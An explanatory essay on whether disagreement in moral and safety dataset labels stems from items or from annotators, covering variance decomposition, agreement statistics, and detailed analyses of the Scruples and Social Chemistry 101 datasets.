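# Whether Disagreement in Moral and Safety Labels Comes from the Items or the Annotators

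## What it means for disagreement to come from items or from annotators

Moral and safety datasets pair texts with people's judgments of them. Dataset builders show people an anecdote, a rule of conduct, a social media post or a chatbot's reply, and ask whether the behaviour was wrong, the post hateful or the reply unsafe. Companies and researchers use the answers to train and test language models and content filters. The people are called annotators, the texts are called items, and each judgment is called a label, or a rating if it is a point on a scale. Many annotators work through crowdsourcing platforms, which pay them per task.

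A single annotator can make a mistake, so dataset builders usually collect several labels for each item, often only three to five according to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026), and merge them into one. For ratings on a scale, they usually take the average. For yes/no questions, they usually take the majority vote, which *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the dominant strategy. Merging hides how much the annotators disagreed. Under majority vote, a post that three of five annotators find hateful gets the same label as a post that all five find hateful. Some builders therefore publish disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's own judgment, sometimes with the annotator's age, politics or country.

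Such releases let researchers ask why annotators disagree. The disagreement may be concentrated in certain items that would divide any group of people, or it may come from lasting differences between annotators that appear across items. If an anecdote divides people because it leaves out a crucial detail, the dataset's builder can add the detail or flag the item. But if the votes vary with annotators' politics or religion, the majority label depends on whom the builder recruited, and rewriting the item may not help.

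### Error or viewpoint

For a long time machine learning practitioners treated disagreement as error. They assumed that each item had one true label, that annotators sometimes got it wrong, and that the solution was more labels or better annotators. Dawid and Skene's influential 1979 model is a statistical version of this view. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), places it at the root of a large family of later methods. The model assumes one hidden true label per item and a table of error rates for each annotator. An algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true labels, estimates how often each annotator departs from them, gives the more dependable annotators more weight, and guesses the labels again, repeating until the estimates stop changing. Under these assumptions, an annotator who keeps departing from the consensus can only be unreliable.

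Some crowd workers click at random to finish sooner, and comparing their labels with a second and third opinion is a cheap way to catch them. But the same check also flags people who read carefully and see the matter differently.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early and much-cited case against the assumption of one true label. They worked with medical text, which is far removed from moral judgment. Workers read a sentence with two marked terms and chose the relation it expressed between them, such as a drug treating a disease. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose the same relation. Another said that when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Workers disagreed about this one because a reader has to infer that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo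 and Welty took the disagreement as a measure of the sentence's vagueness, and held that a program should receive a smaller penalty for misreading it than for misreading the clear sentence.

Aroyo and Welty scored both sentences and workers. They recorded each worker's choices on a sentence as a row of ones and zeros, with one place per relation, and added up the rows to get a profile of the sentence. The closer that profile was to a single relation, the clearer they considered the sentence. A sentence on which all workers agreed scored 1, and a more confusing one scored 0.61. They scored workers by how far each departed from the others' profile and whether anyone else tended to agree with them. A worker who consistently disagreed with the crowd and had no like-minded colleagues still counted as low quality. Aroyo and Welty thus proposed to stop assuming in advance that the annotator is at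 fault, but not to keep every label.

Their evidence mostly concerns items, sentences that would split almost any set of readers. Later writers put more weight on the annotators. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced "human label variation" as a shared term for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank divides existing methods into those that resolve the variation, by voting or by discarding items with low agreement, and those that embrace it by learning from the separate labels. Plank also asks builders to release those labels, even if only for part of a dataset. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, set out a programme called data perspectivism, which holds that annotator disagreement can carry valid viewpoints and that builders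 should keep it in the data instead of voting it away. They extend this even to tasks that most people consider objective, such as medical decisions.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "bias", statistical deviation and prejudice, and the perspectivist argument depends partly on this distinction. An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a post attacks may understand the post better than the other annotators do. In that case the prejudice is in the average, and a majority vote discards the better-informed label.

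This shows that disagreement can be informative, but not how much of the disagreement in any particular dataset is. Perspectivists acknowledge this. Plank lists separating errors from real variation as an open problem, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest control items, so clear-cut that nobody could reasonably disagree about them, as one way to catch careless annotators. How informative disagreement is also depends on whether the instructions ask annotators for their own opinions or ask them to apply a rulebook. Plank's "variation" includes ambiguity in the item, uncertainty in the annotator's mind, and settled differences of opinion between people. A dataset could have many ambiguous items but hardly any settled differences of opinion, and telling these sources apart requires breaking the ratings into components.

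### A rating as a sum

Educational testing met the same problem decades earlier, with examiners and essays in place of annotators and posts. Its answer was generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, counts among its major achievements that it estimates the size of several kinds of error at once. Applied to annotation, the theory writes each rating as a sum:

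rating = grand mean + item effect + annotator severity + interaction + noise

or, for item *i* and annotator *j*,

xᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + sⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Suppose annotators rate posts for offensiveness from 1 to 5. The grand mean μ is the average of all ratings, say 2.5. The item effect bᵢ is how far a post's own average lies from the grand mean; a crude joke about nurses might be 1.0 above it. Annotator severity sⱼ is a person's stable tendency to judge more harshly or leniently than others across all items; a lenient annotator might have a severity of −0.5. Adding these three parts gives a predicted rating of 3.0. But this annotator is a nurse, and the joke bothers her more than her general leniency would suggest. This adds, say, 0.8 to her rating. It is the interaction cᵢⱼ, a difference between annotators that appears on some items and not on others. The last 0.2, which brings her rating to 4,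 is noise eᵢⱼ. It includes occasion noise, the variation in her ratings if she judged the same post on different days.

Severity and interaction each have a group part and an individual part. If older annotators are on average harsher than younger ones, age accounts for some of the difference in severity. That portion is the group effect, and the rest is individual. An interaction can likewise come from nurses as a group reacting to jokes about nurses, or from one nurse reacting for reasons of her own. The claim that "annotators differ" can refer to any of these effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

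Interactions between items and annotators are easy to miss because they can disappear in averages. Aroyo and Welty compared medical experts with crowd workers and found nearly the same overall accuracy, 0.79 for the experts and 0.81 for the crowd. On the relation "associated with", however, the experts scored 0.31 and the crowd 0.87. The experts tended to see relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't state them, while the crowd read more literally.

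In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate how well emojis captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Each annotator rated emojis from eight language models for every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Differences between the annotators' overall levels made up 29.1% of the variance that Sadab and Sakhawat attribute to random factors, and the interaction between sentence and annotator made up another 22.9%. The sentences themselves made up 7.3%, and 32.6% was residual. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 on a five-point scale, so one of them was far more generous than the other two. The percentages should not be generalized to moral labels, because the task was rating emojis and the sample was only three people, but the same method can be used on moral labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues,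 2026) models labelling with much the same components.

In most moral and safety datasets, each annotator sees only a small share of the items, so the analyst has to estimate the parts by regression. Each item has several annotators, and each annotator has several items. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) calls this structure cross-classified. The standard way to account for it is to include random intercepts, which give each item or annotator its own baseline. The model assumes that the baselines scatter around zero and estimates how widely. An annotator with few ratings gets a baseline close to zero, because a few harsh ratings are weak evidence that the annotator is harsh.

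Omitting the annotator intercept can produce false findings. If twenty liberals and twenty conservatives give ten thousand ratings, a model that treats these as ten thousand independent opinions will greatly understate the uncertainty in any difference between the two groups. The same problem arose when Sadab and Sakhawat compared eight language models. A conventional test, with ratings averaged over the panel, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that used annotators instead of sentences as the unit of analysis found none.

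Such a regression gives a marginal R², which is the share of variance in ratings that the recorded predictors explain alone, and a conditional R², which is the share that the predictors and the random intercepts explain together. In an invented dataset, annotators' recorded traits account for 5% of the variance, item intercepts for 40%, and annotator intercepts for 15%, with the remaining 40% residual. The marginal R² is then 5% and the conditional R² is 60%. Of the 55-point gap, 40 points come from some items being rated higher than others overall, which is not disagreement between annotators. The other 15 points come from differences between annotators that their recorded traits don't explain.

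### Items that differ and items that divide

The 40% for items in that example measures how far apart the items' averages are. The averages are far apart when annotators agree that some items are much worse than others. If every annotator gives a death threat a 5 and a recipe a 1, the item effect is very large even though no one disagrees. This is probably the point people miss most often, because "items explain most of the variance in ratings" sounds like "items explain most of the disagreement".

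Disagreement is the spread among ratings of the same item. μ and bᵢ are the same for every annotator who rates that item, so two annotators can differ only in sⱼ, cᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ. In the invented dataset, these three terms add up to 60% of the variance, assuming that annotators of every kind rated every kind of item. The recorded traits account for 5 of those 60 points, or one twelfth of the disagreement. That fraction is still small, but it is the right one to look at, and the marginal R² understates it.

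"Items drive disagreement" must therefore mean that the spread within an item is larger on some items than on others. In the sum, severity adds the same spread to every item if everybody rates everything, because harsh annotators are harsh throughout. An unusually wide spread on one item then comes from the interaction, or from noise that happens to be greater on that item. A scale with a top and a bottom complicates this, as the examples below show. An item with a wide spread is hard if the split among annotators follows no known trait of theirs, and polarised if it follows a group line, such as liberal against conservative. The item effect does not cause the spread in either case.

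Dataset builders usually report agreement as a single number, most often Krippendorff's alpha, defined as α = 1 − observed/expected. Observed is the disagreement within items, and expected is the disagreement there would be if the same labels were assigned to items at random. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

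Alpha can be low for many reasons, including that some annotators rate more severely than others. In the emoji study, where overall alpha was 0.014, one pair of annotators had a weak positive correlation of 0.166 but an alpha of −0.109, because they used such different parts of the scale. Alpha also depends on which items the dataset builder chose. The expected disagreement in the formula grows when items differ widely, so a dataset that mixes death threats with recipes will have a higher alpha than one of borderline posts, even if the same people judge both in the same way.

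### Four items, four annotators

In a small example, two liberals and two conservatives label each of four posts as harmful or not. They agree on posts A, B and C and split two against two on post D. The last column gives p(1−p), the variance of a yes/no label when a share p of annotators says yes.

| Hard item | Liberal 1 | Liberal 2 | Conservative 1 | Conservative 2 | Share "yes" | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
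| Post A | no | no | no | no | 0% | 0 |
| Post B | no | no | no | no | 0% | 0 |
| Post C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 0 |
| Post D | yes | no | yes | no | 50% | 0.25 |

Here, one liberal and one conservative said yes to post D, and the other liberal and the other conservative said no, so politics doesn't help predict who said yes. If a liberal and a conservative who disagreed swapped answers, the split would follow politics exactly.

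| Polarised item | Liberal 1 | Liberal 2 | Conservative 1 | Conservative 2 | Share "yes" | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | no | no | no | no | 0% | 0 |
| Post B | no | no | no | no | 0% | 0 |
| Post C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 0 |
| Post D | yes | yes | no | no | 50% | 0.25 |

Now politics predicts the vote on post D perfectly, but the last two columns are the same as before, and alpha is still 0.67. Splitting the variation into items, annotators and residual also gives the same result for both tables. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, differences between the posts' averages make up 73% of the variation, all of it agreement. The other 27% is disagreement, of which a quarter is differences in annotators' overall levels and three quarters is residual.

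The two tables differ only in their column headings. Politics accounts for none of the disagreement in the first table and all of it in the second, where a quarter is a group effect and three quarters are an interaction between politics and post. An analyst with the second table could correctly report both that all the disagreement falls on a single post and that all of it follows politics. The item and annotator explanations are therefore compatible here, but checking the annotator explanation requires data on the annotators.

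The second table also shows how group averages can mislead. Liberals and conservatives agree entirely on three posts and disagree entirely on the fourth, but their averages look like a mild general difference in severity, because liberals said yes to half of the posts and conservatives to a quarter. If we added a fifth post that only the conservatives found harmful, the averages would be equal, even though the groups would now disagree on two posts instead of one. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found the same cancellation in a simulation with two comments that divide men and women in opposite directions, and concluded that analysts should never pool annotations across comments before looking for polarisation.

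Their own method gives each comment a score that is near 0 when ratings cluster around one value and near 1 when they form clearly separate peaks. In another of their simulations, a misogynistic comment scores 0.62 among all annotators, but 0.10 among the women alone and 0.37 among the men alone. Gender accounts for a good part of the split, though the men are still somewhat divided. Like this simulated comment, real items are likely to be partly polarised and partly hard.

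Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then asked whether some splits remain however the annotators are grouped. For each comment in four datasets, they searched for any set of at least three annotators, with or without a trait in common, who were not split among themselves. Some comments had no such set in two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment. Every conversation had one in DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations each rated by at least 70 people. They suggest that the relevant group may be missing from panels of five or six, and that DICES is also less polarised. The positive results also call for caution, since three people who happen to agree on one conversation need not be a social group.

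Small panels cause a more basic difficulty because they can split along group lines by chance. Four annotators can split two against two in six ways, and two of the six follow the group line. Even if politics had no bearing on post D, a two-against-two split would follow party lines one time in three. With ten liberals and ten conservatives, a ten-against-ten split would do so by chance about once in 92,000 times. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their estimates improved only marginally beyond around 20 annotators per item, though DICES was their only source with panels that large. Aroyo and Welty had found that the pattern of answers for their medical sentences settled at about 15 workers. Both numbers are several times what most datasets offer, so for most items the evidence about groups has to be pooled across many items.

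When a dataset records no annotator traits, the annotators' ID numbers are still somewhat useful. If two people repeatedly take the same side when annotators disagree, they probably have something in common. Belay and colleagues group annotators by how often each pair agrees on the items both have labelled. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin texts labelled for sentiment, eleven annotators fell into three clusters. However, the procedure fixes the number of clusters beforehand, so it would have returned three even if there were no distinct groups.

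The last table has no hard or polarised items. Three annotators agree on every post, and the second conservative says yes to all of them.

| Severe annotator | Liberal 1 | Liberal 2 | Conservative 1 | Conservative 2 | Share "yes" | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 0.19 |
| Post B | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 0.19 |
| Post C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 0 |
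| Post D | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 0.19 |

Alpha drops to 0.29, and three out of four posts now look contested. All of the disagreement comes from one person, but a builder who relied on agreement scores would conclude that this dataset has worse items than the other two. Annotators' overall levels now account for three quarters of the disagreement, up from one quarter.

The politics column is misleading here as well. Conservatives said yes to 63% of posts and liberals to 25%, a wider gap than in the table where politics did decide the vote on post D, but one strict person in a group of two is enough to produce it. Including an intercept for each annotator protects against this mistake. The model can then attribute the strictness to the person, and it detects a group effect only when the effect appears across several members of the group. When a group has few members, though, a real group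 effect may be absorbed into the individual baselines.

### Yes/no labels and single ratings

In the last table, the severe annotator is as severe on Post C as on the other posts, but the other annotators have already said yes to it, and the scale has no higher answer. A constant difference in severity therefore still produces more spread on some items than on others, only because the scale has a ceiling. This effect alone puts a quarter of the table's disagreement in the residual.

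Yes/no labels have this problem in an extreme form. Their variance is p(1−p), which depends only on p, the share of yes votes. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. An average near the middle always means that annotators disagree, so a finding that "moderately harmful items attract the most disagreement" is, for yes/no labels, a result of arithmetic. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 may mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. But the scale still limits the variance, which can reach 4 when the average is 3 but cannot exceed 1.75 when the average is 1.5. Comparisons of variance between items are fair only if the items have similar averages, or if the model allows for the limits of the scale.

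The other weakness is that annotators nearly always judge an item only once. Suppose Liberal 1 called post D harmful and Liberal 2 did not. They may hold firm and opposite views of the post, or both may have been wavering and would answer differently next week. With one rating for each combination of annotator and item, only the sum of the interaction cᵢⱼ and the error eᵢⱼ can be estimated, as a Council of Europe text on generalizability theory explains for tests. Sadab and Sakhawat could report a separate interaction between sentence and annotator because each annotator had rated every sentence eight times, with different emojis. Any effect specific to one combination of annotator, sentence and set of emojis was still mixed with the noise.

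A single rating can't separate an annotator's settled opinion from random variation, but this is less of a problem when comparing groups. If several liberals and several conservatives rate the same post, the random variation averages out within each group as the groups grow. Individual annotators have no one else whose ratings can substitute for their own repeat ratings. With enough annotators, single ratings can therefore establish that a post is polarised, but the same annotators must judge a hard post again to establish that it divides people with settled opinions rather than people who are each unsure.

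## Scruples: community verdicts on 32,000 personal anecdotes

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects personal conflicts, and strangers' verdicts on them, from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. People there describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users give their verdicts as one of five abbreviations, usually followed by their reasons, so each of these users acts as an annotator.

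| Forum abbreviation | Verdict | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| NTA | The other party is wrong | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone is wrong | 4.8% |
| NAH | No one is wrong | 8.9% |
| INFO | More information needed | 2.1% |

The posts date from November 2018 to April 2019. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, and they recovered the original version of each story because some authors edit their stories after reading the replies. A program extracted the votes from abbreviations in the comments. In a hand check, 9% of the votes it had recorded against the author were something else, so a lone dissenting vote is sometimes a recording error.

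The corpus has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments, or 19 per anecdote on average. The median is eight, because a few anecdotes with thousands of judgments raise the average. *Morality in the mundane* (2023) explains that the forum gives each post the verdict of its top-voted comment. Lourie and colleagues instead calculate each verdict's share of all the judgments on an anecdote, which gives a distribution. One poster asked whether it was wrong to keep quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven annotators blamed the poster and eight did not, so the distribution is 47% to 53%.

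Lourie and colleagues also released 10,000 dilemmas, each pairing two actions taken at random from the anecdotes' titles. Five paid crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one case, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The workers had passed a screening that scored them on how well they agreed with one another, so their labels may show less disagreement than those of unscreened annotators.

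### Split votes and sampling

Lourie and colleagues print a few anecdotes under the headings "clean-cut" and "divisive". In one clean-cut anecdote, a gym-goer designed a whole workout around one machine. In a divisive one, the narrator answers a stranger's request for sex by sending him to a Holocaust museum. But the leading verdict won 56% of the votes on the gym anecdote (five of nine) and 61% on the museum anecdote (38 of 62). Nine votes are too few to show which anecdote divides the community more.

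If 80% of a community takes one side, the chance that eight randomly chosen members all take that side is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and nearly all other outcomes are split votes. At least three of the eight dissent about one time in five, and the side with 80% support fails to win a majority about one time in 18. A split vote among eight annotators does not by itself show that an item is hard, since it is the usual result even when a community mostly agrees. An evenly divided community can also be mistaken for one that mostly agrees, because eight of its members will vote 7–1 or 8–0 about 7% of the time.

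Looking at many anecdotes together helps. The next table shows how often different numbers of annotators would dissent in two cases, one where every anecdote has 80% support for one side and one where half have 95% and half have 65%.

| Dissenters among eight | All anecdotes at 80% | Half at 95%, half at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 35% |
| One | 34% | 21% |
| Two | 29% | 16% |
| Three | 15% | 14% |
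| Four or more | 6% | 15% |

Average support is 80% in both columns. When the anecdotes differ, unanimous and close votes are both more common than sampling alone would produce, and the variance in the number of dissenters nearly doubles, from 1.28 to 2.54.

Like any item effect, this extra spread shows that anecdotes differ, but it doesn't show that any of them divides people. Finding the ones that do requires more votes per anecdote, so that each split can be estimated well. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) selected 135 posts from the same forum, with an average of about 400 verdicts each. Some of these were split almost evenly, and the sampling error with 400 votes is only two or three percentage points, so the forum does contain anecdotes that divide it. But they oversampled controversial posts, so their selection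 can't show how common such anecdotes are.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) covers far more posts, 22,451 from the second half of 2024, with about 30 comments each. It gives each post a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity). With 30 votes, an evenly divided community would score 0.57 on average, because chance usually puts one side ahead.

### The Dirichlet-multinomial model

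Lourie and colleagues deal with sampling by treating the votes as evidence about a hidden distribution. For anecdote *i*, let pᵢ be the five shares that the verdicts would have if the whole community voted, and let Yᵢ be the counts among the Nᵢ people who did vote. The model is

pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α)

Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ)

The first line describes how the community's shares of each verdict vary between anecdotes, and the second draws each annotator's verdict independently from those shares. The variation depends on five positive numbers, α. Their relative sizes set the average share of each verdict, and their sum sets how similar the shares are across anecdotes. With only two verdicts, α = (80, 20) means that nearly every anecdote has a split close to 80–20. With α = (0.8, 0.2), the average is the same, but most anecdotes are nearly unanimous for one verdict or the other.

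In the two-verdict case, if *m* is the average share and A is the sum of α, the variance of a vote count is

N m(1−m) × [1 + (N−1)/(A+1)]

The term before the brackets is the sampling variance, and the factor in brackets measures the extra spread. When A is very large, that factor is close to 1 and sampling accounts for nearly all the variance. In the table's second column, the factor is about 2.

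The method first finds the α that makes the observed votes on all the anecdotes most probable. It then estimates each anecdote's distribution by adding its votes to α. If α is (4, 1) and eight annotators split 4–4, the sum is (8, 5). The first verdict's estimated share is then 62% rather than 50%, because eight votes are weak evidence against the general pattern. If 80 annotators split 40–40, the sum is (44, 41) and the estimate falls to 52%.

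Lourie and colleagues also built this idea into neural networks that predict verdicts from an anecdote's text. When a network gives a verdict a probability of 50%, this can mean that an even split is likely, or that near-unanimity is likely but could go either way. Outputting values of α instead separates the two cases, because large equal values indicate an even split and small equal values indicate near-unanimity in either direction. This slightly improved their best network's predictions. But a network trained on each anecdote's vote shares did equally well on the development data, so the gain probably came from using all the votes instead of the majority label.

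### The best score a predictor could reach

If people disagree about an anecdote, no program can predict every vote on it. To find out how well a program could do, Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle that is given each anecdote's true shares but not the individual votes. They draw a plausible set of shares for each anecdote from its updated Dirichlet distribution, treat these as the oracle's prediction, and score them against the actual votes. They repeat this thousands of times and take the average as their estimate of the oracle's score, which they call BEST.

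Scruples mainly scores predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the prediction gave to the verdict cast. Lower is better, and predicting 20% for each of the five verdicts scores 1.609. On the test anecdotes, the BEST score is 0.742, and the paper's best network scored 1.030.

BEST also measures how divided the community is, because under the model the oracle's cross-entropy equals the average entropy of the anecdotes' verdict distributions. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The average anecdote is about as divided as one with verdict shares of 80%, 10%, 5%, 4% and 1%, which has an entropy of 0.73. For the two-way dilemmas, BEST is 0.498, which corresponds to an 80–20 split. The pooled verdicts in the table of abbreviations have an entropy of 1.13, so knowing which anecdote a verdict concerns removes roughly a third of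 the uncertainty about it. The comparison is rough because heavily discussed anecdotes count for more in the 1.13.

The other two thirds is disagreement within anecdotes, and BEST can't identify its source because the oracle has no information about the annotators. If their politics decided every close vote, a program given their politics could easily beat BEST. The score is an upper limit only for programs that are given the anecdote but no information about the person judging it.

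### Who votes and what they see

Scruples can't be used to test that possibility, because it doesn't record its annotators' politics, religion or other traits, and they aren't a random sample of any population. Vice's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides* reports an August 2019 survey of more than 15,000 forum users. About three quarters placed themselves left of centre, 65% were atheist or agnostic, and 77% were between 18 and 34. Only 3.6% said they commented frequently, and more than half had never posted or commented. The respondents were also volunteers, about 1.5% of the forum's users, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if the forum's users are even roughly like this, an anecdote that would divide religious from secular people could look clear-cut in Scruples because few religious people voted on it.

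The model also assumes that annotators vote independently, but on the forum they can read earlier comments before voting. Lourie and colleagues note that these comments appear below the reply box, which may limit their influence. To test the effect of knowing other people's votes, Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 participants for a verdict and a confidence rating on two dilemmas each, showed some of them how the forum had split, and asked again. Participants who saw the split changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group that did not. They did so more often when more of the forum disagreed with them.

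On the forum, this kind of influence would pull later votes towards the early majority. Votes on the same anecdote would become more alike, and vote splits would vary more between anecdotes. Real differences between anecdotes produce the same extra spread, so BEST would overstate how much the community's members privately agree.

To look for structure among annotators in the dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 more crowd workers judge the same 20 pairs. They then fitted a latent trait model, which places each annotator on one or more hidden scales that shift the odds of each answer. If people differ mainly in how they weigh a few concerns, such as harm and fairness, these scales should explain much of the pattern in their answers, but they explained little. The test was demanding, however, because it compared the trait model with one that reproduces the frequency of every complete set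 of 20 answers. With over a million possible sets and only 1,000 annotators, those frequencies largely reflect chance, which no trait could explain. Lourie and colleagues add that random pairs often combine unrelated actions, neither of them clearly worse. The result makes one or two dominant moral dimensions unlikely in these dilemmas, but smaller ones could still exist.

### Following individual users

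Reddit comments carry usernames, so researchers can follow the same annotator from post to post. In a 2021 master's thesis, *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online*, De Candia found that users' history on Reddit influences their verdicts. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) measured how well such a history predicts verdicts, using about 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 users. The verdicts were on forum posts that also went into Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of rules of conduct. Their models predicted whether a user would blame the post's author from the post's title and either an ID number for the user or a numerical summary of the user's other comments.

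| Test data | Always "not at fault" | User's ID only | User's other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and users both seen in training | 70% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| New users, familiar posts | 70% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| New posts, familiar users | 71% | 66.7% | 66.5% |

A model trained on other people's verdicts on a post predicts a user's verdict correctly about 86% of the time, even for users who were not in its training data. On new posts, it does worse than a program that always finds the author not at fault. Other people's verdicts on the same post are therefore a far better guide than the user's own past verdicts, mostly because of the item effect: nearly everyone blames some authors and almost no one blames others. Differences between annotators show up in how much a user's history improves predictions on familiar posts. An ID number carries no information about a new user, so the gain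 from history is the increase from 84.3% accuracy with only an ID to 86.0% with the user's history, which removes about a tenth of the errors.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a user's past comments were more useful for predicting their verdicts on new posts when the comments were chosen for similarity to the post. With no comments, the model had an accuracy of 67.0% and a macro F1 of 56.0. Five random comments by the user raised these only to 67.1% and 58.1, but the five most similar to the new post raised them to 71.4% and 62.6. Always answering "not at fault" would be about as accurate as the best of these results. The improvement is clearer in macro F1, which averages performance on the two verdicts, so always giving the more common one scores poorly.

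If users differed mainly in severity, random comments should help the model nearly as much as similar ones. The advantage of similar comments suggests an interaction, in which a user is strict about, say, money but lenient about family quarrels. Another explanation is that the model learns about the conflict itself from comments on similar conflicts, whoever wrote them. Giving the model equally similar comments by other users would help separate these explanations. Comments in which users described themselves, for instance by age, gender or identity, gave an F1 of 58.6. This was the best result among the four kinds of self-disclosure that Henderson and colleagues compared, but well below the result for similar comments.

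Plepi and colleagues' predictions were better for conflicts within families than between strangers or co-workers. They concluded that personal history helps more when the people in the conflict are close. With users' comments, F1 rose from 59.2 for distant relationships to 65.7 for families. With only an ID number, it rose almost as much, from 58.9 to 64.5, so family conflicts may simply be easier to predict.

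Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole Reddit Community*, tested directly for a group difference. They analysed 126,716 verdicts by 18,111 users, using only cases where both the user and the poster being judged had stated their age and gender in their own posts. Their regression had random intercepts for both posts and users, so the result can't be explained by some posters being more blameworthy or some users being harsher. Users were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. The effect was 5.4 points when the poster and the other party in the conflict were of opposite genders, and close to zero when they shared a gender.

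This interaction between annotator and item, a gap of 3.2 points, accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance in these verdicts, so nearly all the disagreement on the forum must have other sources.

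## Social Chemistry 101: how far annotator traits explain judgments of everyday conduct

Unlike Scruples, *Social Chemistry 101* records its annotators' traits. About 30,000 of its situations come from the same forum that Scruples uses. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built the dataset to collect the unspoken rules behind everyday moral reactions, which they call rules of thumb, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am."

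### Writing and rating the rules

Paid crowd workers wrote the rules in response to 104,000 one-sentence situations. Forbes and colleagues took these situations from the titles of r/AmItheAsshole posts, titles from a confessions forum, sentences from a collection of simple stories, and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind, as if explaining good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, and had to make sense without the situation.

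The result was 292,000 rules, which often conflict with each other. In one situation, the narrator punches a friend who stole from them. One rule for this situation is that injuring people is unacceptable, and another is that it is OK to want revenge. A single person could accept both, so a conflict between two rules is not a disagreement between annotators.

Annotators labelled the rules on 12 attributes. One of these, social judgment, is a five-step scale of acceptability: very bad, bad, expected or OK, good, and very good. The instructions asked annotators to record the judgment already stated in the rule, not their own moral opinion. For example, an annotator who sees nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am should still mark it as bad, because the rule calls it rude.

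Annotators could express their own dissent through a separate question, called anticipated agreement, about what portion of people would probably agree with the rule. The options were under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50% (labelled "controversial"), about 75–90%, and over 90%. This is a forecast of disagreement for each item, and two annotators can give different forecasts for different reasons. They may disagree about the conduct itself, or they may have the same opinion of it but different ideas of what other people think. The two are hard to separate because people tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions, as Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*

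### The 400 rules with 50 annotators each

Most rules have labels from only one annotator, and a smaller share have labels from five. Forbes and colleagues also had 50 annotators label each of 400 rules, 100 from each of the four sources. Galarnyk and colleagues report that 100 people did this work, so the average annotator labelled about 200 of the 400 rules. The public release leaves out the annotators' traits, so researchers who want them have to ask the dataset's creators.

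All 100 annotators lived in the United States. There were 56 women and 44 men. Of the 100, 64 were under 40, 62 had a bachelor's degree, 83 described themselves as white only, and two as Black only. The records also cover income, class, marital status, children and whether the person lived in a city, suburb or rural area. Forbes and colleagues measured politics by the voting record of the annotator's state over four national elections, which is a poor guide to any one resident's views.

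The 400 rules are not typical of the dataset. According to *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), the first five annotators had disagreed strongly on them. Yet one of the rules is "It is good to be patient." Probably no one would object to that, and the first annotators may have disagreed only over whether the belief is common or universal.

Galarnyk and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032 for the human annotators' forecasts on these rules, which is no better than chance agreement. The selection of rules probably accounts for much of this, because it left out those on which everyone gives the same forecast. The exact value is also doubtful, because alpha cannot fall below −1/49, or about −0.02, when every item has 50 labels. Some labels must have been missing, or the calculation combined annotators into groups.

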